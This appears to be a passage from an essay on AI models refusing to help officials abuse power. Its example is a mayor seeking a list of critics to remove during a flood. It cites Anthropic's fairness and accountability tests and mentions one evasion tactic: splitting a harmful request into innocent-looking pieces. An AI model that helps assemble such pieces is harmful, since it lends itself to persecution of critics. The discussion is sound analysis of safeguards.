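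Some requests are obviously wrong, such as one for a list of the mayor's critics to remove on the pretext of the flood. Anthropic suggests asking whether power is being used through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can check it, and whether it is used openly. The mayor's list fails all three tests, and the software should refuse the request. An ordinary removal list can pass them even if it contains 20 mistakes.

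Relying on that refusal would be a mistake. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100 percent of the time. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A mayor could also ask for the list in pieces that each look innocent. Anthropic wants Claude to watch for this, but a model that sees only one piece has no more information than the clerk in Paris had.

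A mistaken refusal does less harm if the software openly declines to plan the removals and keeps working on everything else. Officials who are sure they are right can then draw up the list by hand, but they will need help from other people, any of whom can refuse.
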